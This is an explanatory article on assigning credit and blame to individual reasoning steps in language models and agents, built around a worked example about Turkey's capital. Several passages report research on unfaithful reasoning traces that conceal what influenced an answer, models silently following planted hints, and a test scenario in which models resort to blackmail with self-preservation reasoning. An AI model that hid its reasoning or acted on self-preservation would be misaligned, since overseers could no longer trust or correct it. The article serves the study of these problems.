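# Attributing outcomes to intermediate reasoning steps in AI systems

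## What it means to credit or blame a reasoning step

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Before answering a hard question, many such models write out intermediate work in which they restate the problem, recall facts, calculate, and follow ideas that they sometimes abandon. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Credit assignment is the task of deciding how much each part of the trace contributed to the result. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The reward often arrives only once, after a long series of choices, and does not show which choices led to it.

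### How a model writes a trace

A model works in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything it has written so far. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms, where the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the reward comes when the answer is complete.

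Because of the random draw, known as sampling, the same model can produce different traces and different answers for the same question. Even a small difference in a trace can change the answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model naming the British head of state. The model names Queen Elizabeth if it happens to write that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024. The paper reports many such forks in tests on GPT-3.5, some of them at places where few readers would look, such as a punctuation mark.

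A rollout is one complete continuation from a given point in a reasoning trace. By sampling many rollouts from the same point, a researcher can estimate how often the model would have ended with each answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that causal claims require this sampling, because a single trace is only one of many that the model could have written. Most positions in a trace seem to matter little. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, sampled hundreds of rollouts per position from two small models and found that the mix of final answers stayed steady or changed slowly over most of the text, but shifted abruptly at a few points. They used multiple-choice questions and fairly short traces, so the pattern may not hold for longer reasoning.

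A step is the unit of reasoning that receives credit or blame. Single tokens are usually too small for this, and the size of a step varies from study to study. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) treats each sentence as a step, and its traces on difficult mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences. The outcome is whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the final answer, its correctness, or the success of a task.

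### How an agent's run differs

An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes commands. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and an action, and the environment returns a result, from which the model continues. A step in an agent's run is usually one action. Zhang puts typical runs at ten to more than a hundred turns, and cites a software repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

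The environment changes as the agent acts, and much of it never appears in the text, which is a greater difficulty than length. In a flight-booking example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, the agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Mistakes can also compound, because later actions start from the state that earlier ones left behind. Before anyone can assign blame for a failure, someone also has to decide what counts as one. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that got the customer a better result, but it failed the test as written.

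### A withdrawn mistake in six steps

Suppose that someone asks a model on which continent the capital of Turkey lies, and the model writes this trace:

1. I need the capital of Turkey, and then the continent it lies on.
2. The capital of Turkey is Istanbul.
3. The historic centre of Istanbul is on the European side of the Bosporus, so the answer would be Europe.
4. Wait, that is wrong: Istanbul is the largest city, but it is not the capital.
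5. The capital is Ankara, which lies in Anatolia, in Asia.
6. The answer is Asia.

Someone who asks which step was responsible for a result could be asking which step was incorrect, which step changed the outcome, or which step training should reinforce (make more likely in future). The false claim about Istanbul shows why these questions should be kept separate, though people often treat them as one.

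Step 2 is incorrect whatever happens afterwards, but annotators need rules for judging the steps around it. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) marks a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, and as correct if it repairs the error or starts a sound new approach. Under these rules, steps 2 and 3 are incorrect and steps 4 and 5 are correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang et al., 2026) starts from the stricter principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. It labels the whole text up to a given step, so once an error has entered, every longer stretch also counts as erroneous. Applied literally, this rule would make the Istanbul trace erroneous from step 2 onward, despite its right answer. Jia and colleagues limit the rule to reasoning without self-correction. For other traces, they sketch an extension that deletes retracted claims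 and judges only what remains, which would make the Istanbul trace correct again from step 4.

The choice of rule has practical effects. Yang and colleagues tested three process reward models, which score the steps of a trace, on solutions that all ended in the right answer. The models recognised 98, 93 and 79 per cent of the error-free solutions as correct, but 88, 59 and 27 per cent of the solutions containing mistakes that the writer later corrected.

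Whether step 2 changed the outcome is a separate question, which requires comparing the model's answer with what it would have answered had it written something else at that point (a counterfactual contrast). The trace alone can't show this, because the same six sentences could appear in any of three cases. The model may nearly always catch the slip, so that step 2 made no difference. It may catch the slip only some of the time, in which case step 2 lowered the chance of a right answer and this run was lucky. Or the slip may have led the model to make a check it would otherwise have skipped, which raised the chance of a right answer.

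The sentence that withdraws an error also may not be the one that put the model on course for the right answer. Bogdan and colleagues describe a model that was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first pursued 20, reasoning that each of the five digits takes four bits. In rollouts from successive sentences, expected accuracy fell over sentences 6 to 12, then rose steeply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number via decimal. That led it to the right answer, 19. It did not explain until sentence 66 that 20 was wrong because leading zeros do not count. A reader looking for the correction would probably have picked sentence 66, although the decisive change came about fifty sentences earlier. A model can also appear to withdraw an error without really correcting it. *FoE* (2026), a study of how errors spread through traces, classes about a third of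 the model's responses to errors in its first solution as "fake correction".

Assigning credit for reinforcement means deciding what the model should write more often in future. The simplest reward depends only on the final answer. This reward is easy to compute wherever a program can check answers, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it does not show which step caused the success or failure. Zhang notes that some widely used training methods give every token in a trace the same advantage, a measure of how much better a choice turned out than expected. If the Istanbul trace earns a positive advantage for its right answer, training pushes the model towards the false claim in step 2 as well as the correction in step 4.

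Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose rewarding a step for how much it changes the probability of a correct final answer. They argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to explore and find a solution. On this view, step 2, though false, deserves blame only if it made a correct answer less likely. Jia and colleagues object that such a score depends on what comes after the step, which makes the actual error hard to locate. Much of this disagreement is about purpose. Setlur and colleagues want a model that reaches right answers more often, while Jia and colleagues want a scorer that can locate the mistake, and a score could serve one aim well and the other badly.

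Researchers often blur this distinction when they label steps. To avoid paying human annotators, they have a model finish the solution several times from each step, and mark the step correct if at least one rollout reaches the right answer. Step 2 would often pass, since the model can recover from it. When Yang and colleagues used two different models to finish the solutions, the labels agreed on only 79 per cent of steps. The choice of model can change the chance of recovery, but not whether Istanbul is the capital of Turkey. These labels therefore measure the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, even though researchers call them correctness labels.

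### Who needs the answers

People training models need to know what to reinforce. Developers debugging a failing system mostly want to find the step that changed the outcome, because changing that step may prevent the next failure. Finding a false sentence helps them only if the sentence had an effect. Investigators examining a harmful decision have a narrower task because they are asking about one past run, which an average over many runs may not describe.

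Monitors, whether people or programs, read traces to catch errors or misconduct, and they can sometimes do so without knowing what caused the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly distinguished answers that had changed from those that had not, but seven analyses of model internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. This is only weak evidence that reading traces helps, because a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

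### Why reading the trace does not settle its causes

Reading what the model wrote may not answer these questions, because a trace can be unfaithful, meaning that the written reasoning does not match the process that produced the answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the question should influence the answer through the trace, but it can also do so through a shortcut that bypasses the trace.

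In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked the reverse question, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs for the first wording and 126 of 200 for the second. Each trace looks reasonable on its own, and neither mentions a leaning towards "no". Across 4,834 such pairs of questions, the share that met the researchers' criteria for unfaithfulness ranged from 0.04 per cent for the best model to about 13 per cent for the worst.

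Newer models still omit influences on their answers from their written reasoning. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) planted wrong answers in the text surrounding exam questions and tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All eleven followed the simple hints more often than chance would explain, frequently without mentioning them. When decoding the hint required a calculation, the rate of unacknowledged following fell close to the baseline for most models. This suggests that models tend to reveal an influence in their reasoning text when using it takes substantial computation, but may not when it takes little.

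The written reasoning can also fail to show when a model decided on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer from its activations, the numbers computed inside the network as it runs, well before a monitor could tell it from the text. The gap was widest on easy recall questions. The question about the Turkish capital is of that kind, so a model might already have been heading for "Asia" while it wrote step 3.

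Stated reasons can mislead in the other direction, by looking important when they are not. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail, and found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the decision, even though they read like a motive. The text of a reasoning trace can still affect the answer. In the same study, a trace influenced by a hint pushed the model towards the hinted answer after the researchers had removed the hint from the question, although the trace never mentioned the hint.

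Many users never see the raw trace. Some providers show a summary instead, and Li and colleagues warn that summaries may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, though they have not tested this. A tidy summary of the Istanbul trace would keep only steps 1, 5 and 6, so its readers could not ask about the false claim.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about single steps has to come from several sources. Predictions of the outcome, updated after each step, show where the estimated chance of success rises or falls. Theories of counterfactuals and shared responsibility define what it means for one step among many to make a difference. Experimenters regenerate the reasoning from a chosen step and compare the resulting answers. Methods that need less compute force the model to answer early, or use its attention patterns and activations. Experiments on false claims track whether a model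 later revises or keeps them. Training experiments test whether assigning credit to smaller parts of the reasoning produces better models. Human and automated judges read a finished record and name the step they hold responsible. Researchers also return an agent and its environment to an earlier state and continue the run from there, with or without a change. Incident investigators try to explain a single decision from whatever records survive.

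## How predicting the outcome turns into credit for steps

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, raised the credit assignment problem in 1961. A program that wins a game of chess has made a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky considered dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions would get a millionth, but thought this could work only if the decisions hardly depended on one another. Researchers still disagree about what should replace equal shares. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists nine common measures of an action's influence on an outcome. Nearly all start from a prediction of the outcome. The simplest way to turn a prediction into credit is to compare the prediction before and after the action.

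### Passing credit back along a chain

John Holland gave an early answer in his work on classifier systems, which are programs made of many if-then rules that trigger one another by posting messages. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) compares each rule to a middleman in an economy. Every rule has a strength, a running estimate of its usefulness. Rules whose conditions hold make bids that grow with their strength, and the highest bidders act. A winning rule passes its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it and receives the bids of any rules it triggers in turn. For example, a rule with a strength of 80 that bids an eighth of it passes back 10 each time it wins. When a reward arrives from outside, the rules active at the time share it, and over repeated runs the reward moves back towards the start of the chain.

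The algorithm needs no memory of long sequences, but it is slow. In a chain of n rules, the earliest rule gains nothing until the chain has run about n times. Holland's remedy was a general rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as going home. This rule is still active when the reward arrives, so the next time the plan runs, it can pass some of the gain to the rule that starts the plan.

A rule might also receive bids without contributing to success. Suppose one rule prepares the situation in which a second rule succeeds, while a third, the parasite, only posts the message that triggers the second. Holland argued that the parasite would eventually lose its strength, because the second rule also needs the right conditions in the environment and often fails to act. When that happens, the parasite loses its own bid and receives nothing in return. Holland left open the case in which the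 parasite acts at the same time as the rule that prepares the situation. According to Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), parasites proved hard to get rid of, and the difficulty of assigning credit split the field. One camp stopped trying to credit single rules and instead kept or discarded whole sets of rules based on their overall performance. A reasoning trace can contain something like a parasite, such as a stock phrase about checking carefully that often precedes a useful check without helping to cause it.

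*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave a mathematical basis for passing credit back to earlier steps by treating it as a prediction problem. In one example, a forecaster estimates each day how likely it is to rain on the coming Saturday. A conventional learning method waits until Saturday and compares every forecast with the weather, while a temporal-difference method compares each day's forecast with the next day's. If the forecast is 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday, the temporal-difference method immediately raises its forecasts for days like Monday. The difference between the two forecasts is the temporal-difference error.

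Learning from a later guess can be better than learning from the real outcome, even when that outcome will soon be available. Sutton illustrates this with a board game in which a player reaches a new position, which leads to one known to lose 90 per cent of the time, and then happens to win. A method that learns only from outcomes would rate the new position as a winning one, while a temporal-difference method would rate it as bad. The second rating is better because the win came from later luck.

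Sutton also describes a case where this reasoning fails. Suppose players usually lose from the bad position but always win when they reach it from the new position. The later prediction is then misleading because it doesn't depend on how the player got there. In a reasoning trace, the predictor has access to the whole text so far, so it could in principle account for the history, but a learned predictor may still fail to use the relevant part.

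Sutton tested the idea on a small random walk, in which a marker starts in the middle of five positions and moves left or right at random until it leaves at one end. Each method was trained to predict the chance of leaving on the right, using 100 training sets of ten walks. Learning from the final outcome alone gave the worst estimates. With repeated passes over the same walks, the method that relied entirely on the next prediction did best. With a single pass, a mixture of the two did best, because purely stepwise learning carries information back by just one position per walk. Holland had found the same delay in long chains of rules.

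Sutton points out that the bucket brigade assigns credit to the rules that caused other rules to act, while temporal-difference learning assigns credit purely by order in time. Under temporal-difference learning, a step therefore gets credit if the prediction rises when the step appears, even if something else caused the rise.

### Value and the change in value

Let R be the outcome of a trace, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let s be the question together with everything the model has written so far. The value of s is the expected outcome from that point:

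V(s) = E[R | s]

With outcomes of 1 and 0, this is simply the probability that the model will answer correctly if it continues in its usual way. The credit for a step is the change in value that comes with it:

credit = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

When the answer is complete, there is nothing left to predict, and the value equals R. Now add up the credits for a trace of T steps, writing V₀ for the value at the start and V₁, V₂ and so on for the value after each step:

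(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (R − V₍T−1₎) = R − V₀

When the credits are added up, every value between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The sum is therefore the final result minus the result expected at the start. Sutton used the same cancellation to show that one version of temporal-difference learning makes the same adjustments as learning from the final outcome, while spreading the computation over the sequence.

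Credit measured as the change in value is closely related to the advantage, which Pignatelli and colleagues define as the expected outcome after taking an action in a given situation, minus the value of the situation. In a reasoning trace, this credit equals the advantage. Adding a given sentence to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the expected outcome after the step is the value of that longer text. In an agent's run, the two can differ because the environment responds after each action. If an agent sends a sensible request to a server that happens to be down, the value falls even though the choice was good. The advantage averages over the responses the agent might have received, so getting this particular response doesn't lower it.

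A step can have a high value without contributing to the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a toy task in which the first choice alone decides whether the agent succeeds. After a good first choice, success is certain, so every later action has an expected outcome of 1. But none of those actions affects the outcome, so each has an advantage of zero.

The same reasoning offers some protection against crediting steps that merely accompany useful ones. If a stock phrase always precedes a useful check, the predicted chance of success does not change when the phrase appears, so the phrase gets no credit. This works only if the predictor has not learned to treat the phrase itself as a sign of success.

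### The Istanbul trace in numbers

The trace about the capital of Turkey shows how these definitions apply to a mistake that the model later takes back. Suppose the model answers the question correctly half the time, and rollouts from each point in the trace give the following values.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets out the plan | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 2. Claims that the capital is Istanbul | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
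| 3. Concludes that the answer would be Europe | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 4. Withdraws the claim | 0.15 | 0.70 | +0.55 |
| 5. Names Ankara and places it in Asia | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| 6. Answers "Asia" | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The credits add up to 0.5, which is the outcome of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. The false claim gets −0.4, and the withdrawal gets 0.55, more than any other step. Step 3 is also part of the mistake, but it gets only −0.05 because the claim about Istanbul had already caused most of the drop in value.

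GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training reasoning models, instead gives every step in a trace the same credit. The model answers the same question several times, and each trace's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *GraphHCA*). If four of eight answers are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the Istanbul trace gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. GRPO assigns that 1 to all six steps, including the false claim. Every step in a trace with a wrong answer would get −1, including any sound steps.

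If the model almost always catches this slip, the value might fall only from 0.60 to 0.59 when it writes the false claim, giving the claim a credit of −0.01. The withdrawal would also get very little credit, since it was already expected. The credits for the same sentences could therefore change during training as the model gets better at catching its own mistakes.

It also follows that making an error and repairing it brings no net credit if the repair returns the model to the chance of success it had before the error. In the Istanbul trace, steps 2 to 4 come to −0.40 − 0.05 + 0.55 = +0.10, because the value was 0.60 before the false claim and 0.70 after the withdrawal. Perhaps the model had now ruled out a tempting wrong answer. A model could not improve its expected total by planting mistakes in order to correct them. The planted mistake would lower the total by 0.40 at once, and the credits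 after it would average zero over the possible continuations, because the value of 0.20 after the mistake already includes the chance of a repair.

These results assume the values are correct, but a learned predictor will get some of them wrong. Suppose it overrates any text that sounds like a correction. The credits still add up to the outcome minus the predicted starting value, because the last step is measured against the actual outcome. But the correction gets too much credit, and later steps lose the same amount although nothing was wrong with them. Zhu and colleagues mention a similar, older result called potential-based shaping. Adding differences of this form to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the result does not specify which function to use.

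Measuring the last step against the real result is important. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program, the earliest known use of a temporal-difference method, adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next. Sutton explains that it never corrected its evaluation of the final position against the result of the game. A useless function that gave every position the same score would have satisfied this procedure perfectly. Samuel observed the program getting worse during long periods of self-play, and Sutton suggests that it may have drifted towards such evaluations.

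### Credit in hindsight

In 2019, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a different approach, hindsight credit assignment, which works backward from the outcome. It compares how often a step occurs in runs that reached the outcome with how often it occurs in all runs, and gives the step credit if it is more common in the successful ones.

For a right or wrong answer, this comparison leads back to the values in the table. All the probabilities below are for the same point in the trace, just before the step. By Bayes' rule,

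P(step | success) = P(step) × P(success | step) / P(success)

Dividing both sides by P(step) gives

P(step | success) / P(step) = P(success | step) / P(success)

The right-hand side is the value after the step divided by the value before it. For the false claim, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.60, or one third. For the withdrawal, it is 0.70 / 0.15, or about 4.7.

Of 1,000 rollouts from the end of step 1, 600 succeed. Suppose that the model claims Istanbul is the capital in 250 of the 1,000, and that only 50 of those 250 reach the right answer. The claim then appears in 25 per cent of all the rollouts but only 8.3 per cent of the successful ones, a third as often. Of 1,000 rollouts from the end of step 3, 150 succeed. Suppose that the model withdraws its claim in 200 of the 1,000, and that 140 of those 200 succeed. The withdrawal then appears in 20 per cent of all the rollouts but 93 per cent of the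 successful ones, since only 10 runs recovered without it.

A ratio above 1 always means that the value rose, and a ratio below 1 that it fell, but the size of the ratio can be very different from the size of the change. A step that raises the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent has a ratio of 2, while one that raises it from 60 to 90 per cent has a ratio of only 1.5. Ratios therefore emphasise steps that improve an almost hopeless attempt. The ratios over a whole successful trace multiply to 1 divided by the starting value, which is 2 for the Istanbul trace. Zhu and colleagues take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

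The two kinds of credit can also agree exactly on average. In the version that Pignatelli and colleagues list as the hindsight advantage, a step gets 1 minus the inverse of its ratio if the run succeeds and nothing if it fails. The false claim gets 1 − 3 = −2 when the model goes on to answer correctly, so all the blame for it oddly comes from runs that succeeded in spite of it. Those are a fifth of the runs that contain the claim, so its average credit is −0.4, the same as its change in value. The withdrawal gets about 0.79 in 70 per cent of cases, which averages 0.55.

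In practice, the hard part is estimating how likely a step was given the outcome. The original method trains another model to do this, and a later variant runs the language model again with the outcome in its input. Zhu and colleagues avoid both by using the ratio of values. Their method pools the rollouts of a task, merges identical situations into a graph, and estimates the chance of success from each situation. For their exact derivation, they assume that an action always has the same result in a given situation and that the chance of success depends only on the current situation.

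This method was designed for agents, which may visit the same room or web page many times. It would probably do little for free-form reasoning, because two traces rarely contain exactly the same text up to a given point, and the method gives a step zero credit when it is the only recorded transition out of a situation.

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, changes the timing of the reward. It trains a recurrent network, which reads a run in order and retains information from earlier steps, to predict the final reward at every point. It then replaces the single reward at the end with a reward at each step, equal to the change in the prediction. With perfect predictions, the Istanbul trace would lose 0.4 when the model made the false claim and gain 0.55 when it withdrew the claim. The step rewards must add up to the original reward, so RUDDER also gives the starting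 expectation of 0.5 as a reward at the beginning. Since no run's total changes, the best policy stays the same. Learning is faster because, under an ideal redistribution, the expected future reward is always zero and the learner needs only the immediate reward. But if the network's prediction drops only several steps after a mistake, the penalty will fall on whatever the model was writing by then.

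Counterfactual contribution analysis, or COCOA, which Meulemans and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses a weakness in the original hindsight method. That method can estimate how likely an action was, given a situation the agent reached later. But a later situation often contains a record of the action. This is always true of a reasoning trace, because the full text includes the claim about Istanbul. The probability of the claim in hindsight is then 1 whether or not it helped, and the method becomes as noisy as ordinary learning from rewards. COCOA works back from the reward itself, or from a description of what earned it, to estimate whether the agent would still have got that reward after a different action. It divides the probability of the reward after a given action by the overall probability of the reward, then subtracts 1. For the right answer in the Istanbul example, the false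 claim scores 0.20 / 0.60 − 1, or about −0.67. The alternatives to it, which lead to a right answer about 73 per cent of the time, score +0.22 on average. The learner can therefore use one run to learn about actions it did not take, provided that its estimates of these probabilities are good.

### Whether an actor needs a critic

All these methods rely on a prediction of success. Demski argues that learning to act generally depends on learning to predict. When a forecaster gives a low chance of rain and it rains, the forecaster knows which prediction was wrong and in which direction to change it. Someone learning to act gets much less information, because a reward does not show which earlier actions produced it or what the alternatives would have brought. If a company earns 100,000 in a quarter, that figure alone does not show whether to reward its chief executive, because the company might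 have earned more under someone else.

Demski concludes that learning to act has to use predictions. Actor-critic learning is a standard way to do this in reinforcement learning. The critic learns to estimate the value of each situation. The actor chooses actions, and the learning algorithm makes an action more likely if the critic's estimate rises after it and less likely if the estimate falls. In the Istanbul trace, the critic would supply the values in the table, and the actor would be the language model that writes the steps.

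Readers of the essay objected that policy-gradient methods can learn without a critic. The simplest of these, REINFORCE, makes all the actions in a run more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. It will often reinforce a bad action, but the mistakes tend to cancel over many runs. The uniform credit described above works in the same way. Suppose every step gets +1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. Runs that include the false claim about Istanbul reach the right answer 20 per cent of the time, so the claim's average credit is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The alternatives average about +0.47. Training will therefore discourage the claim in the end, although it reinforced it in this trace.

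Demski first replied that REINFORCE needs someone to divide experience into episodes to determine which rewards to group with which actions. A reader suggested a version without episodes, in which an action gets less credit for rewards that come later. Demski accepted this as a plausible counterexample. In the revised essay, Demski grants that policy gradients ease the problem, but adds that the estimates are noisier and that the errors may cancel only if the learner keeps returning to similar situations.

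Another reader proposed crediting each contributor according to how much worse the result would have been without it. Demski replied that this requires either rerunning the process without that contributor or having a model that can predict what would happen. A learner acting in the world usually can't rerun the process because it gets only one attempt.

These exchanges count against the strongest form of the argument, since a system can learn to act without learning a separate predictor. Reasoning traces are also an unusually easy case, because each question is a natural episode and rollouts from any point can estimate its value without a trained critic. Demski considers learning from repeatable simulations a kind of cheating, because the simulation already serves as a model of the environment. The argument is much stronger for an agent that may be unable to start again because it has sent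 an email or changed a live database.

Averaging over many runs also does not identify the responsible step in any one of them. Training with REINFORCE can stop a model from calling Istanbul the capital without establishing what that claim did in the trace above. Saying that the claim lowered the expected reward by 0.4 requires an estimate of how the run would have gone without it. A learned predictor can provide that estimate, but Pignatelli and colleagues caution that the usual estimates of an action's value capture correlation, so even an accurate predictor may misidentify what caused the outcome.

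## Theory of counterfactuals and shared responsibility

A reasoning step changed the outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. When a model draws its words at random, this definition does not specify what the model would have written in place of the step, or whether "the outcome" means the average over many runs or the result of the one run that took place.

### The same state with a different step

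Zhang defines the causal credit of a step as the difference between two expected outcomes. Both start from the same restored state, which includes everything that can affect what happens next. The runs also continue under the same rules, such as the same model, sampling settings and grading. Only the next step differs. With R for the outcome, s for the state, a for the actual step and b for a reference step,

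credit of a against b = E[R | restore s, take a, continue] − E[R | restore s, take b, continue]

Each reference step defines a different quantity. In the Istanbul example, the model reaches the right answer 20 per cent of the time after the false claim. The table compares this rate with four references. The first two values follow from the rollout counts in the previous section, and the last two are assumptions.

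| What replaces the claim about Istanbul | Chance of a right answer | Credit of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the model writes next, including the same claim again | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Whatever the model writes next, except the same claim | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| "The capital of Turkey is Ankara" | 0.95 | −0.75 |
| "The capital of Turkey is Edirne" | 0.15 | +0.05 |

The −0.40 is the advantage used in training. A developer who wants to know what a particular correction would achieve needs the −0.75. Edirne lies in the European part of Turkey and the model might be slower to notice that mistake, so the claim about Istanbul earns positive credit when Edirne is the reference. A step's credit therefore means little unless the researcher states the reference.

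### What would have happened in this run

These contrasts are averages, but someone looking at the Istanbul trace might ask whether that particular run would still have been right without the false claim. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: what tends to occur together, what happens if someone changes something, and what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that research on language models often doesn't clearly separate the last two.

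Average success rates can leave it completely open whether a mistaken claim changed the outcome of a single run. The model succeeds 20 per cent of the time with the claim and 73 per cent of the time with something else in its place. If the random draws that let the model recover from the mistake would also have led to a right answer without it, then every run that succeeded with the claim would have succeeded anyway. If those draws would otherwise have led to a wrong answer, none of those runs would have succeeded without the claim. Both possibilities fit the same two percentages. For runs that failed after the claim, the percentages give a narrower range, since between 67 and 92 per cent of them would have succeeded without it.

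Two groups of researchers independently proposed holding the random draws fixed. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the idea with a model whose output gives its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with new random draws, the output may thank the user for asking and never explain the choice. This difference could come from the new draws rather than the change of colour. With the original draws, the output describes purple as the colour of lavender.

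To reuse the draws, both groups rewrite the sampling step using the Gumbel-max method. For each token in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number u from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability p and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token with the largest value of log p + u

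This selects each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. Once the software has stored the random numbers, nothing random remains, so a researcher can change an earlier word, let the model compute new probabilities, add the same numbers and see what the model would have written.

The method tends to keep the tokens the model actually wrote. Suppose token A had a probability of 60 per cent and token B 40 per cent, and the model wrote A. If a change to the earlier text raises A to 70 per cent, the method always produces A again, whereas a new draw would produce B 30 per cent of the time. If the change lowers A to 30 per cent, the method still keeps A half of the time. Chatzi and colleagues changed one token in each of several thousand answers and found that reusing the original draws kept the rest of the text closer to the original than making new ones. But small changes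 could still have large effects. When they renamed the heroine of a sea story from Lyra to Maeve, the opening stayed the same, but the ending changed from the loss of everyone she loved to a reunion with a lost lover.

Ravfogel and colleagues use the same method without stored random numbers. They start from a finished text and sample random numbers that could have produced it, which lets them ask how a sentence would have read if an altered model had written it. They edited a small model, GPT2-XL, to place the Louvre in Rome, and then regenerated sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6 per cent of the new sentences mentioned Rome, and many changed in unrelated ways. These side effects would have been hard to separate from ordinary variation if the sentences had been regenerated with new random numbers.

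### Whether to run the model again

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2026) argues for a much simpler way to find out what the model might have written after a different prompt, which is to run it on that prompt, several times if necessary. The original output does not affect the result. The same reasoning applies to a changed step, where the text before the step stays the same and the model generates everything after it again.

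Beckers starts from the premise that designers intend a language model to define probabilities, and that the way a computer imitates random draws is an implementation detail. Suppose the software uses the time of day to generate its random numbers. If that detail were part of the model, what it would have written after another prompt could depend on when the imagined run took place. If the draws are truly random, the original run shows only what followed from the original text. Each token depends on all the text before it, so after a change, the model generates every later token in a situation that the original run did not reach.

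Reusing the draws also adds assumptions. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that two sampling methods can give identical probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular run. They justify their choice of method mainly by its long use in research on human decisions. Beckers shows that the bias towards the actual output can be strong. If a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and a change to the prompt leaves those probabilities alone, the stability requirement implies that the model would certainly have picked the same number. Running the model again with new draws could give any of the 1,000.

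The bias helps when changing a few words and keeping the rest of a text, and Beckers mentions follow-up work that uses it to compare models with fewer samples. It is unhelpful for finding a small change that would have led to a very different answer. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always makes the observed token more likely, and keeping a word is different from keeping an idea. The random numbers are also tied to positions in the text, so replacing a sentence with a longer one would pair later words with the wrong numbers.

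Running the model again is the better default for assigning credit to steps. It works with any model that a researcher can restart from a chosen point, and it directly estimates the average contrast that Zhang defines. Fixing the draws does not change that average, although it may reduce the number of runs needed to measure it. The dispute matters only for claims about a single run, where the Gumbel-max method gives a definite answer by adding an assumption, while Beckers's approach gives the same 73 per cent whether the actual run succeeded or failed.

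### Direct and total effects

A step can affect the answer by changing the steps that follow it. It can also affect the answer directly, because the model conditions each token on all the text before it. Replacing a step and regenerating everything after it measures the total effect. Replacing the step but keeping the text between it and the answer measures the direct effect.

Chatzi and colleagues measured both in a test for bias. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, invent people by listing their attributes in a fixed order, with sex near the start and income near the end. They then changed a person's sex and regenerated either everything after it, which gives the total effect, or only the text from income onwards. In both versions, most incomes stayed the same or moved in favour of men, and the total effect varied more. The invented men and women had the same median income,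 so comparing medians would have missed the effect.

In the Istanbul trace, the false claim has a large total effect, lowering the chance of a right answer from 73 to 20 per cent. Its direct effect, with steps 3 to 5 held fixed, is probably close to zero, because step 5 already puts the capital in Asia. The direct effect is also hard to measure here. If step 2 correctly named Ankara, step 4 would withdraw a claim the model had not made, and the model would be continuing text it would almost never have written.

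### Why records may not show whether a step helped

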